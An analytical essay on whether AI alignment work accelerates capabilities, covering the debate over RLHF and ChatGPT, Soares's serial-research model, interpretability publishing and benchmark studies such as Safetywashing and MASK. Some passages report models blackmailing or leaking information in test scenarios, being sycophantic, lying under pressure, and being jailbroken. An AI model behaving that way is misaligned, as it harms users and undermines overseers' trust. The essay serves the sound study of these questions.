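Christiano then responded to the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI. He thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have built it as it became more valuable. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to accelerate it, so he expected their accidental contribution to speeding it up to be small. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes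 would turn the public against new ones.

Other critics said that RLHF hides a model's faults and so removes the pressure to fix them properly. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. The second method produces realistic cases of a model misleading its overseer, which is the failure researchers most want to study. He also doubted that visible faults would have pushed companies to find deeper solutions, because they would probably have found another patch.

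He conceded that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if training on human judgments can never work. He also denied that every improvement to RLHF counts as progress in alignment.

In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not one of the top 10. He estimated that his work had sped AI up by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer, though he called both figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

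### What was ChatGPT worth?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought Christiano had badly underestimated RLHF's effect. He considered it almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had never caused as much excitement. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

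He also did not accept that others would have built it anyway. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case. In that time, he said, Anthropic was the only other capability-focused laboratory to set up RLHF, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT was new in several other ways. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 as a service for software developers, whereas the public could use ChatGPT directly through a simple chat page. The underlying model had also improved considerably since GPT-3, which most people had not noticed until they saw ChatGPT. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that GPT-4 would have got people's attention if ChatGPT had not. He also believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with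 ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was himself motivated by safety.

Comparing two models that OpenAI had sold to developers comes close to testing the claim about imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with the full RLHF procedure. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was better by a real but modest amount. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data, and the first model had already learned from human ratings. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human feedback, and it can't show how a chatbot would have done if nobody had developed either. An older result favours Habryka. Stiennon and colleagues had found that people preferred an RLHF model's summaries to those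 of an imitation model ten times its size.

One participant suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. Companies worry a great deal about bad answers when deciding whether to release a chatbot, so average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka thought one example was the Bing chatbot nicknamed Sydney, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which turned hostile towards some users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training in general, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka thought this plausible and offered a bet. Neither side had Microsoft's training records, which could settle the question.

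Habryka and Christiano mostly settled their argument about the $10 billion once they had explained their numbers. Habryka was counting everything companies spent on AI in 2023, including internal spending by Google and Microsoft, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in total. On that basis ChatGPT had added 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree. Christiano had earlier objected that if every event in AI had effects this large, they would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out that it is the variances that add up, not the effects. If 100 independent events each move investment by $10 billion up or down, the standard deviation of the total is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion.

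They still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, his figure for RLHF is one to two months, before allowing for the chance that others would have invented it anyway. Their estimates for RLHF therefore ranged from a few days to a couple of months, and nobody had data that could narrow the range.

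Habryka also worried about who had joined the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and expected them to make regulation harder. Another participant expected large companies to welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Who joined the race may matter more than the number of weeks by which it sped up, and a count of weeks does not include it.

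Christiano made two concessions that hurt his case more than anything about ChatGPT. First, the techniques that RLHF was supposed to prepare for mostly didn't work on models of GPT-3's size. They needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else until better models arrived. Second, he thought the best argument against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped to train large language models. Several of them had, and they are credited on both OpenAI's early RLHF papers and its early GPT papers.

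The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) extended the charge to practical alignment work in general, which he called "extremely accelerationist" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it began posting abuse, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. He compared alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the mechanism is part of what makes the weapon a threat.

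In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) developed this into a claim about incentives. Companies pay for alignment because customers, governments and the press want well-behaved products. He argues that this "market-supplied safety" makes powerful AI arrive sooner but does little about the danger that worries him most, the power such systems give to anyone who has one. For example, an obedient AI with its safeguards removed could help a cult design a virus. He suspects that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

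Nielsen's premise weakens the charge against individual researchers. If the market supplies this kind of safety, a company that loses one alignment researcher will hire another, so the departure does little to reduce safety or prevent acceleration. His argument better supports putting extra effort into things that companies won't pay for, such as defences against pandemics, which is roughly what he recommends.

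### The overhang argument

Everyone in this dispute so far has assumed that it is better for powerful AI to arrive later. Christiano thought that what he called an overhang would eliminate most of the benefit of delay.

He argued that without RLHF, language models would have continued to improve but remained awkward to use, and people would have underestimated them for longer. Once somebody made them easy to use, everyone would have caught up at once, making the change faster and more abrupt. Similarly, if companies spend less on training now, they have more room to increase spending quickly later. He would much rather the first AI that transforms the economy came from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems, because these would show reward hacking and deception in forms worth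 studying.

ChatGPT's reception gives some support to the first part of this. Models had become more capable since GPT-3 without much public notice, and when people did notice, they reacted suddenly. It is hard to say how much larger the shock would have been a year or two later.

The argument also depends on what causes the delay. An overhang builds up if models get better while nobody can use them easily, but if chip factories fall behind, there is much less to catch up on later. The argument also assumes that people would not use the extra time to agree on limits. One commenter asked why they couldn't also decide not to rush when the delay ended. Christiano claimed only that the overhang cancels most of the benefit of delay, which leaves some reason to prefer it.

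### Soares's serial years

Soares thought even a short delay could be very valuable. In 2022 he had criticized a common defence of alignment research, the claim that it may advance capabilities but advances alignment more. He used a simple model to show how such research could still do harm.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces in which each step depends on the one before. The four pieces can be done at the same time, but extra staff can't shorten any of them, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

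If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. But if some line of research completes all 900 parallel years of work and also brings AGI forward by two years, only 24 years are left and alignment fails.

The arithmetic is right, but the example depends heavily on AGI being 26 years away. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years leaves 38, which is plenty. If it is ten years away, the serial work won't be finished either way. Bringing AGI forward by s years changes whether the work is finished in time only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 25 + s years from now.

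The guesses about ChatGPT can be put into this model. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. Bringing it forward by two years then lowers the chance of finishing the serial work in time by 2/40, or 5 percentage points. Sixteen weeks, the top of Habryka's range, would lower it by about 0.8 points, and Christiano's few days by about 0.03. Anyone judging a piece of research has to compare this loss with what the research adds. The parallel work is also necessary in the model, so finishing it could be worth a small loss if it would not otherwise get done in time.

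So Soares is right that "more alignment than capabilities" is not a sufficient defence. Whether most alignment research does harm depends on how much of the remaining work is serial, and his evidence on that is historical. He doubted that anyone could have reached general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of concentrated thought by one person. He also thought that technical fields often develop around slightly bad concepts until a new generation replaces them, and that alignment might need several such rounds. These examples show that some problems require serial work, but not that alignment is one of them, and Christiano expected researchers to make progress for a long time without solving any fundamentally confusing problem. The model also depends on people doing the thinking, at human speed.

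Soares made an exception for the kind of theoretical research that MIRI did. He considered it more serial than most alignment work, and he trusted the people who did it not to publish advances that would help build AGI. The exception favored the organization he directed, though it does follow from the model. One reader complained that because so much of this reasoning is about things that haven't happened yet, anyone can use it to justify the work they are already doing.

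In a later discussion, another critic denied that the serial work can proceed separately from capability research. He argued that aligning a system requires knowing its architecture and how it learns, which are capability questions. He compared alignment to safety research on nuclear fusion, which people can hardly do without also working out how to build a reactor. If he is right, faster capability research also speeds up the serial work.

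The same critic imagined that a fifth of capability researchers left to work on alignment because they were worried about it. He guessed that this would slow AI progress by only 5 to 10%, and that those who remained would be the unworried ones, so the leading laboratories would have few insiders to raise the alarm when dangerous systems came close. But if AGI is 20 years away, a slowdown of 5 to 10% would delay it by one or two years, which Soares would consider a lot.

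### Can capability research help alignment?

Some people went further and argued that capability research is good for alignment. The 2022 forum post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* makes this case. Its author had given up studying AI strategy because every conclusion depended on what AGI would look like, and nobody knew.

Language models have since given alignment researchers something realistic to study. When InstructGPT lacked information about a subject, it produced confident nonsense, which readers compared to a student bluffing through an exam. This gave researchers a concrete example of something like deception. Companies also want their products to give accurate answers, so capability researchers end up working on a problem that alignment researchers care about too.

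The post also argues that parts of alignment may have to wait for more capable models. A system needs some idea of what a person wants before it can want to help them, rather than merely appear helpful. The author thought models did not yet have enough of this understanding and might get it only through further capability research. For example, a model can't follow instructions as intended until it can work out what the user means. But Byrnes's point about competence applies here too, because understanding a person's wishes does not make a system care about them.

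Several respondents doubted that capability research teaches people much about how AI works. One compared it to trying new engines and recording only whether they run better or worse than expected. This respondent argued that to understand an engine, you have to open it and put sensors inside, and that most capability researchers do nothing similar. The author replied that you need to have the engine first.

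Another respondent compared speeding up capability research to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years. They would wake up with better systems to study, but would have lost the work they could have done in the meantime. The respondent saw an exception only if more capability research now would make later progress more gradual, and thought it would not, because enough computing power for AGI probably existed already and the research was what was missing.

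One participant compared two schedules. The first allows ten years before AGI, with the right kind of system available only for the last two, and the second allows six years with it available throughout. If a year's work without the right systems is worth v times as much as a year's work with them, the first schedule is worth 8v + 2 and the second is worth 6, so the longer schedule is better if v is more than one half.

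The history up to 2022 suggests a low v. MIRI had spent years on theory that practising engineers did not use, and nobody could test RLHF until there were networks that could learn from human comparisons. But v probably changed once large language models existed. Alignment researchers then had realistic systems to study and far more experiments than people to run them, so an extra year with the existing models became worth more and the next model became less urgent. One of the replies made this point in 2022. The argument that capabilities help alignment therefore justifies building GPT-3 much better than it justifies hurrying to build its successors.

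### Publishing interpretability research

In 2023 the dispute spread to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the individual steps of a neural network's computation. Soares had long supported it. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he argued that its researchers should stop publishing once they understood AI well enough to improve it significantly. He didn't think they were close to that yet, but he expected that if the field succeeded enough to matter for safety, it would come across serious capability gains first. He wanted researchers in different organisations to share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger AI. He also said it was much more important to keep direct capability research private.

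One respondent thought he was picturing interpretability as a search for a single great insight. If interpretability is more like a set of software tools, it improves because thousands of people use the tools, complain about them and fix small things. The respondent would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily.

In April 2023 the researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested that how widely a result is shared should depend on its risk. Risky findings would go first to a few trusted people, and safer ones to a forum, a preprint server or a conference. They thought basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest findings, and further examples of known mechanisms the least risky.

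The colleagues they consulted disagreed. Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had not helped capabilities because it was still so bad. He guessed that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably also build far better models. Neel Nanda cared more about which research people chose than about whether they published it. He wanted a large and open field, and thought beginners worried about this far too much. Another commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* saw no reason to be more careful with interpretability than with any other work that might advance capabilities.

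This debate had an actual example, which MIRI's 2018 decision to stop publishing had lacked. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capability papers that were motivated by Anthropic's research on "induction heads", and the papers themselves largely support this.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, an attention head compares each token with the earlier ones and collects information from those that match. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, a novel might mention "Mrs Dalloway" and later use the word "Mrs" again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a head in an earlier layer has marked each token with information about the token before it, so "Dalloway" carries a trace of "Mrs". The induction head matches the new "Mrs" to that trace and makes "Dalloway" more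 likely as the next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, proposed that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Olsson's team presented the work as a step towards making language models safe. They had strong causal evidence for small models with only attention layers, but just correlations for larger models.

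Attention takes a lot of computation because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by reading the text once and keeping a running summary, but they used to predict language less well. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why by giving small models two artificial tasks. In one, based on induction heads, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it sees several pairs and has to recall the partner of one item. The older designs did badly, so the researchers built a new layer, H3, that could do both. The last column of the table gives the perplexity of larger models, with 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

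| Layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 computes

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. The shift part remembers the most recent tokens, so the first multiplication can let a value into memory just after its key has gone by. The diagonal part keeps that value for the rest of the text, and the multiplication by Q releases it when the key appears again.

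In *H3*, their own summary of the project, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) say that they used artificial languages like these as a guide. So interpretability research helped them see what the older designs lacked, but they also drew on other work. Associative recall was an older test, the form of the layer came partly from earlier work on more efficient attention, and a separate algorithm made H3 fast.

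Another of their results suggests that the contribution was modest. When the researchers kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest, perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the transformer. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task, reached 19.8 when it was also combined with two attention layers. H3 therefore seems to have improved perplexity by only about 0.2 points over the older layer in this mixed design, which the researchers went on to build with H3 at up to 2.7 billion parameters.

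Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) were even more explicit in *Hyena Hierarchy*, describing their design tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and citing the research on induction heads. Several of them had also worked on H3, which their Hyena layer generalises. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer while using 20% less computing, and on texts of 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

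One commenter in the 2023 debate cited Hyena as evidence that publishing Anthropic's work had done harm. The papers show that capability researchers read and used the work, but not that it sped up the leading models. The H3 and Hyena models were far smaller than GPT-3, and attention-free models, even with 7 billion parameters, still did worse than transformers at recalling rare word pairs from earlier in a text.

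Interpretability researchers continued to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several nonprofits and universities. Soares's closed network had plainly not replaced open research by then, though outsiders cannot count the results that people kept private.

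## Attempts to measure safety progress apart from capability (2022 to 2026)

People who argued about RLHF in 2023 relied mostly on guesses, because hardly anyone had measured how safety research affects capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had already asked safety researchers to start measuring this effect in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

Hendrycks and Mazeika started from the premise that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it or it has bad aims. So if a method raises a safety score and also makes the model more intelligent, its effect on the total danger is unclear. They called the added intelligence a capability externality.

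Suppose a researcher starts with model A. She might produce model B, which has a better safety score and the same general ability, or model C, which is better on both. Model B is the clearer improvement. To show which one she has made, she should measure her method's effect on both the safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs.

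Their example was anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike the model's training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better, so a researcher could report progress on detection just by training a more accurate classifier. But some methods improved detection with little gain in accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought RLHF did poorly by this standard. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences about summaries and code can amount to making it smarter. They suggested training on more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) and honesty, and advised safety researchers to work on the last two.

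Hendrycks and Mazeika described the goal as improving the balance between safety and capabilities or, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio. The ratio can't be literal, because nobody has a common unit for the two. The goal also permits a method that advances capabilities substantially, as long as it advances safety more. In Soares's model of serial research, such a method can do harm. For more cautious researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika offered the stricter rule of avoiding capability externalities altogether.

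They expected the objection that some safety problems can be studied only in more capable systems. They replied that plenty of neglected problems don't need such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the more capable ones. A university group can easily follow this advice, but it is harder for a safety team whose job includes training the company's next model.

### The "Safetywashing" study

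In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks safety researchers use measure anything besides capability. Most of the team, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. The team worried that if a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

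They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes scores on easy and hard tests comparable. The result is a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

Each model is then a point in a space of 12 dimensions. The first principal component, PC₁, is the direction in which these points are most spread out. A model's capability score is its position along that direction:

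capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i.

This is in effect a weighted sum of the 12 results, with more weight on benchmarks that tend to rise and fall with the others. It captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% of the variance in the results of 27 base models, which had no chat training. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

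The researchers then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer. Finally they calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and safety, which compares only the order of the models. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take an invented case of five models. In order of capability, from weakest to strongest, their safety ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Four of the models are one place out and the middle one is exactly in place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, and exactly opposite orders would give −1.

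Ren and colleagues write such a result as 80%. They note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They called any correlation below 40% low. They also correlated the safety scores with how much computing was used in training, for the 21 chat models where they could find or estimate it.

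The table gives a selection of their results for chat models. A positive number means that the more capable models scored as safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 | 81.6 |
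| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 |
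| Calibration error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 20.1 (with accuracy) | – |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

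Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. They concluded that a laboratory can improve its alignment scores without making anything safer, and that many arguments about how alignment differs from capability draw "distinctions without a difference".

The table does not fully support that conclusion. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people like, which is alignment only in the sense of task reliability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test come closer to measuring what a model is trying to do, and the more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues noted that ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while the other two test how it tends to behave. They added that nobody should trust even this distinction without measuring it.

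Ren and colleagues had good reason to distrust safety categories, because tests in the same category can correlate very differently with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both count as tests of robustness, but ANLI's correlation was 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests' correlations were all negative. BBQ, a test of social bias, has an ambiguous part, where the right answer is that the text doesn't say, and a part where the text supplies the answer. Their correlations were −37.3% and 76.8%, respectively. The second part was meant only as a comparison for the first, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind had reported it as a measure of safety.

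Measures of calibration can have the same problem, depending on the formula. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the formula also penalises being wrong. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

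The case against scalable oversight is weaker. Researchers in this area use GPQA because its questions are too hard for most people to check, and they test whether a method helps a weaker judge reach the right answer. Stronger models naturally answer more of the questions, so evaluating an oversight method requires keeping the models fixed and comparing the judge's accuracy with and without it. Ren and colleagues accept that such controls exist, but they think the norms for using them are weak. In earlier research on image recognition, people proposed safety measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually returned to measures that didn't.

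### What a correlation across models leaves out

The correlations describe a particular set of models, which differ in many ways besides capability. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the team's LessWrong summary, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer. If their developers also gave them more safety training, safety would rise with capability in the data even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader added that a developer could change a benchmark's correlation just by choosing which models to include.

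adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a cause and might not hold for later models or new training techniques. The team had expected this for sycophancy in particular. TruthfulQA had once followed scale less closely than it did by 2024, and they thought sycophancy might go the same way.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a given safety method works. If a new method raised the safety score of each of the five invented models by 20 points and left capability unchanged, the correlation would still be 0.8 because the models would stay in the same order. Conversely, resistance to jailbreaks has a low correlation with capability, but a new defence against jailbreaks could still make models more capable. To find out how a method affects safety and capability, researchers have to compare the same model before and after applying it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022.

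Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If five models score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, but the differences are too small to be of much use in a company's advertising. A low correlation can also come from a bad test. A benchmark that produced random scores would usually have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues say clearly that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

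The correlations can help researchers choose problems. If a safety property has improved with every larger model, it will probably improve again, and a safety researcher may be more useful elsewhere. The LessWrong summary calls this a "Bitter Lesson", after an essay on how methods that exploit more computing power keep overtaking clever ones that don't. Byrnes similarly advises leaving alone the problems that others will solve anyway, but he relies on a forecast rather than a measurement.

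adamk and colleagues would ideally like to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If someone succeeded, safety benchmarks would correlate more strongly with capability and, by this standard, look more open to safetywashing. A high correlation may therefore mean that a benchmark never measured safety, or that it did and developers have learned to solve the problem as they scale their models.

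### Results on newer models

Ren and colleagues published their study at NeurIPS in 2024, and developers have since replaced the models it covered. Later tests mostly support the claim that more capable models are not automatically safer, but they show less clearly whether safety improves or worsens as capability increases.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when simply asked for its beliefs. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (Spearman correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.10) between models' safety and their ratings on Chatbot Arena.

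Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with other behaviour in about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but do worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail somebody or leak information (−0.44). Individual models differed widely in those scenarios, with Mistral-Large blackmailing somebody or leaking information in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

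Wang and colleagues then tested more models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail shrank to −0.16 across 40 models, and the correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was statistically clear, so the data are consistent with either a moderate negative relation between capability and avoiding blackmail or none.

They also warn about small samples. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents seemed more willing to help with harmful tasks. The correlation between the two kinds of safety score was −0.64 for those seven models, but 0.02 for 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The original study had a larger sample of 26 chat models, but some were closely related,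 and a figure such as the 33% in its table could easily have been quite different.

A benchmark's design can also distort its safety scores. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the group, had the best score. Another benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records as safe or unsafe. A program that labelled every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main measure.

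Sycophancy had one of the most worrying results in 2024, but newer evidence on whether it worsens with capability is mixed. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that among small models that process images and text, the larger ones were much less sycophantic, though it tested them on the narrow task of rating pictures of fantasy characters. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested two models on 100 hard mathematics problems with wrong hints. GPT-5.1 gave in to the hint on 8% of them and the much older GPT-3.5 on none. But on easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24 to 32% of the time. The researchers suggest that it couldn't construct an argument for the wrong answer on the hard problems. If so, convincing sycophancy may require some capability.

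"Safety" may not be a single quantity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from the 2024 study and compared some of the tests that had not tracked capability. The three jailbreak tests correlated with one another, but many of the others correlated very little. A company could therefore improve a model's score on one of these tests and learn almost nothing about how it would do on the rest.

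Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability differed in safety from one developer to another, and that among models from the same developer, the relation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. They could not establish the cause, but developers' choices in post-training plausibly matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, similarly reports that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses by more than general improvement would predict.

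### Working out what the user wants

The experiments so far mostly concern misbehaviour. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied a more everyday part of alignment, finding out what people intend. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical description of a decision in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part was the task the user had in mind. Another language model played the user and opened with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the real aim was to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant could ask questions for up to 15 turns before committing itself. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranked 15 possible tasks from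 most to least likely.

On average, the models ranked the correct task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work (from the GDPVal benchmark) and 32% in computer tasks (from Terminal-Bench). Random guessing would give about 7%. GPT-5.4 usually committed to a choice within about two turns.

To compare this skill with capability, Dai and colleagues used a score based on where the true task stood in the assistant's final ranking:

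CommitRank = 1 − (rank − 1)/14.

First place scores 1, eighth place 0.5 and last place 0. They then asked how much of the difference between models' average scores could be explained by how well those models did with full instructions.

| Setting | Explained by capability (%) | Independent of capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 43 | 39 |
| Computer tasks | 50 | 39 |

The remainder is presumably noise. The statistical evidence for the 39% is stronger for computer tasks (p = 0.017) than for professional work (p = 0.055). Shopping served as a control because all 14 models scored similarly when told what to buy (81 to 88%). Their CommitRank still ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. After correcting for capability, models that were good at identifying the task in one setting also tended to be good at it in the others.

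Dai and colleagues conclude that task alignment is separate from capability, but Ren and colleagues might have suspected the same benchmark of largely measuring capability. If the shares explained by capability are squared correlations, as is usual, they correspond to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71, roughly as high as those among the capability benchmarks in the 2024 study. Both descriptions can be true, because even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained, and people who hoped for different results may disagree about whether that is a lot.

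It is also doubtful whether the independent part has anything to do with a model's aims. In a small experiment with more specific shopping requests, people playing the assistant identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models instead read the human assistants' conversations, their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could therefore draw the right conclusion when someone else had asked good questions, but were bad at asking such questions themselves. Dai and colleagues then trained a small model on the shopping task with reinforcement learning, and its success rate rose from 15% to 24%. Asking good questions seems to be a skill that standard tests don't measure, but it is one that customers would pay for and that a model with hidden aims could also have.

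### Sorting the research itself

Measuring models can't settle which research counts as alignment research. In 2024 the researcher Richard Ngo proposed classifying research by how people do it. He thought the terms "aligned" and "capable" suit AI systems but are poor descriptions of research, because nobody can reliably predict what a discovery will be good for. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life. Ngo also argued that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good, and that much AI research fits neither category because it improves performance in a narrow area and will never matter for AGI.

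Ngo suggested two questions to ask instead, and his examples form a grid based on the answers. The first is whether the research deals with average performance or with the worst thing a system might do, perhaps rarely and when it predicts that no one will notice. The second is how far the research tries to understand what happens inside a system. This ranges from engineering, which aims to make the system work, to behavioural science, which describes what it does, to cognitive science, which explains why.

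| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries) |
| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations (theory of the kind MIRI did) |

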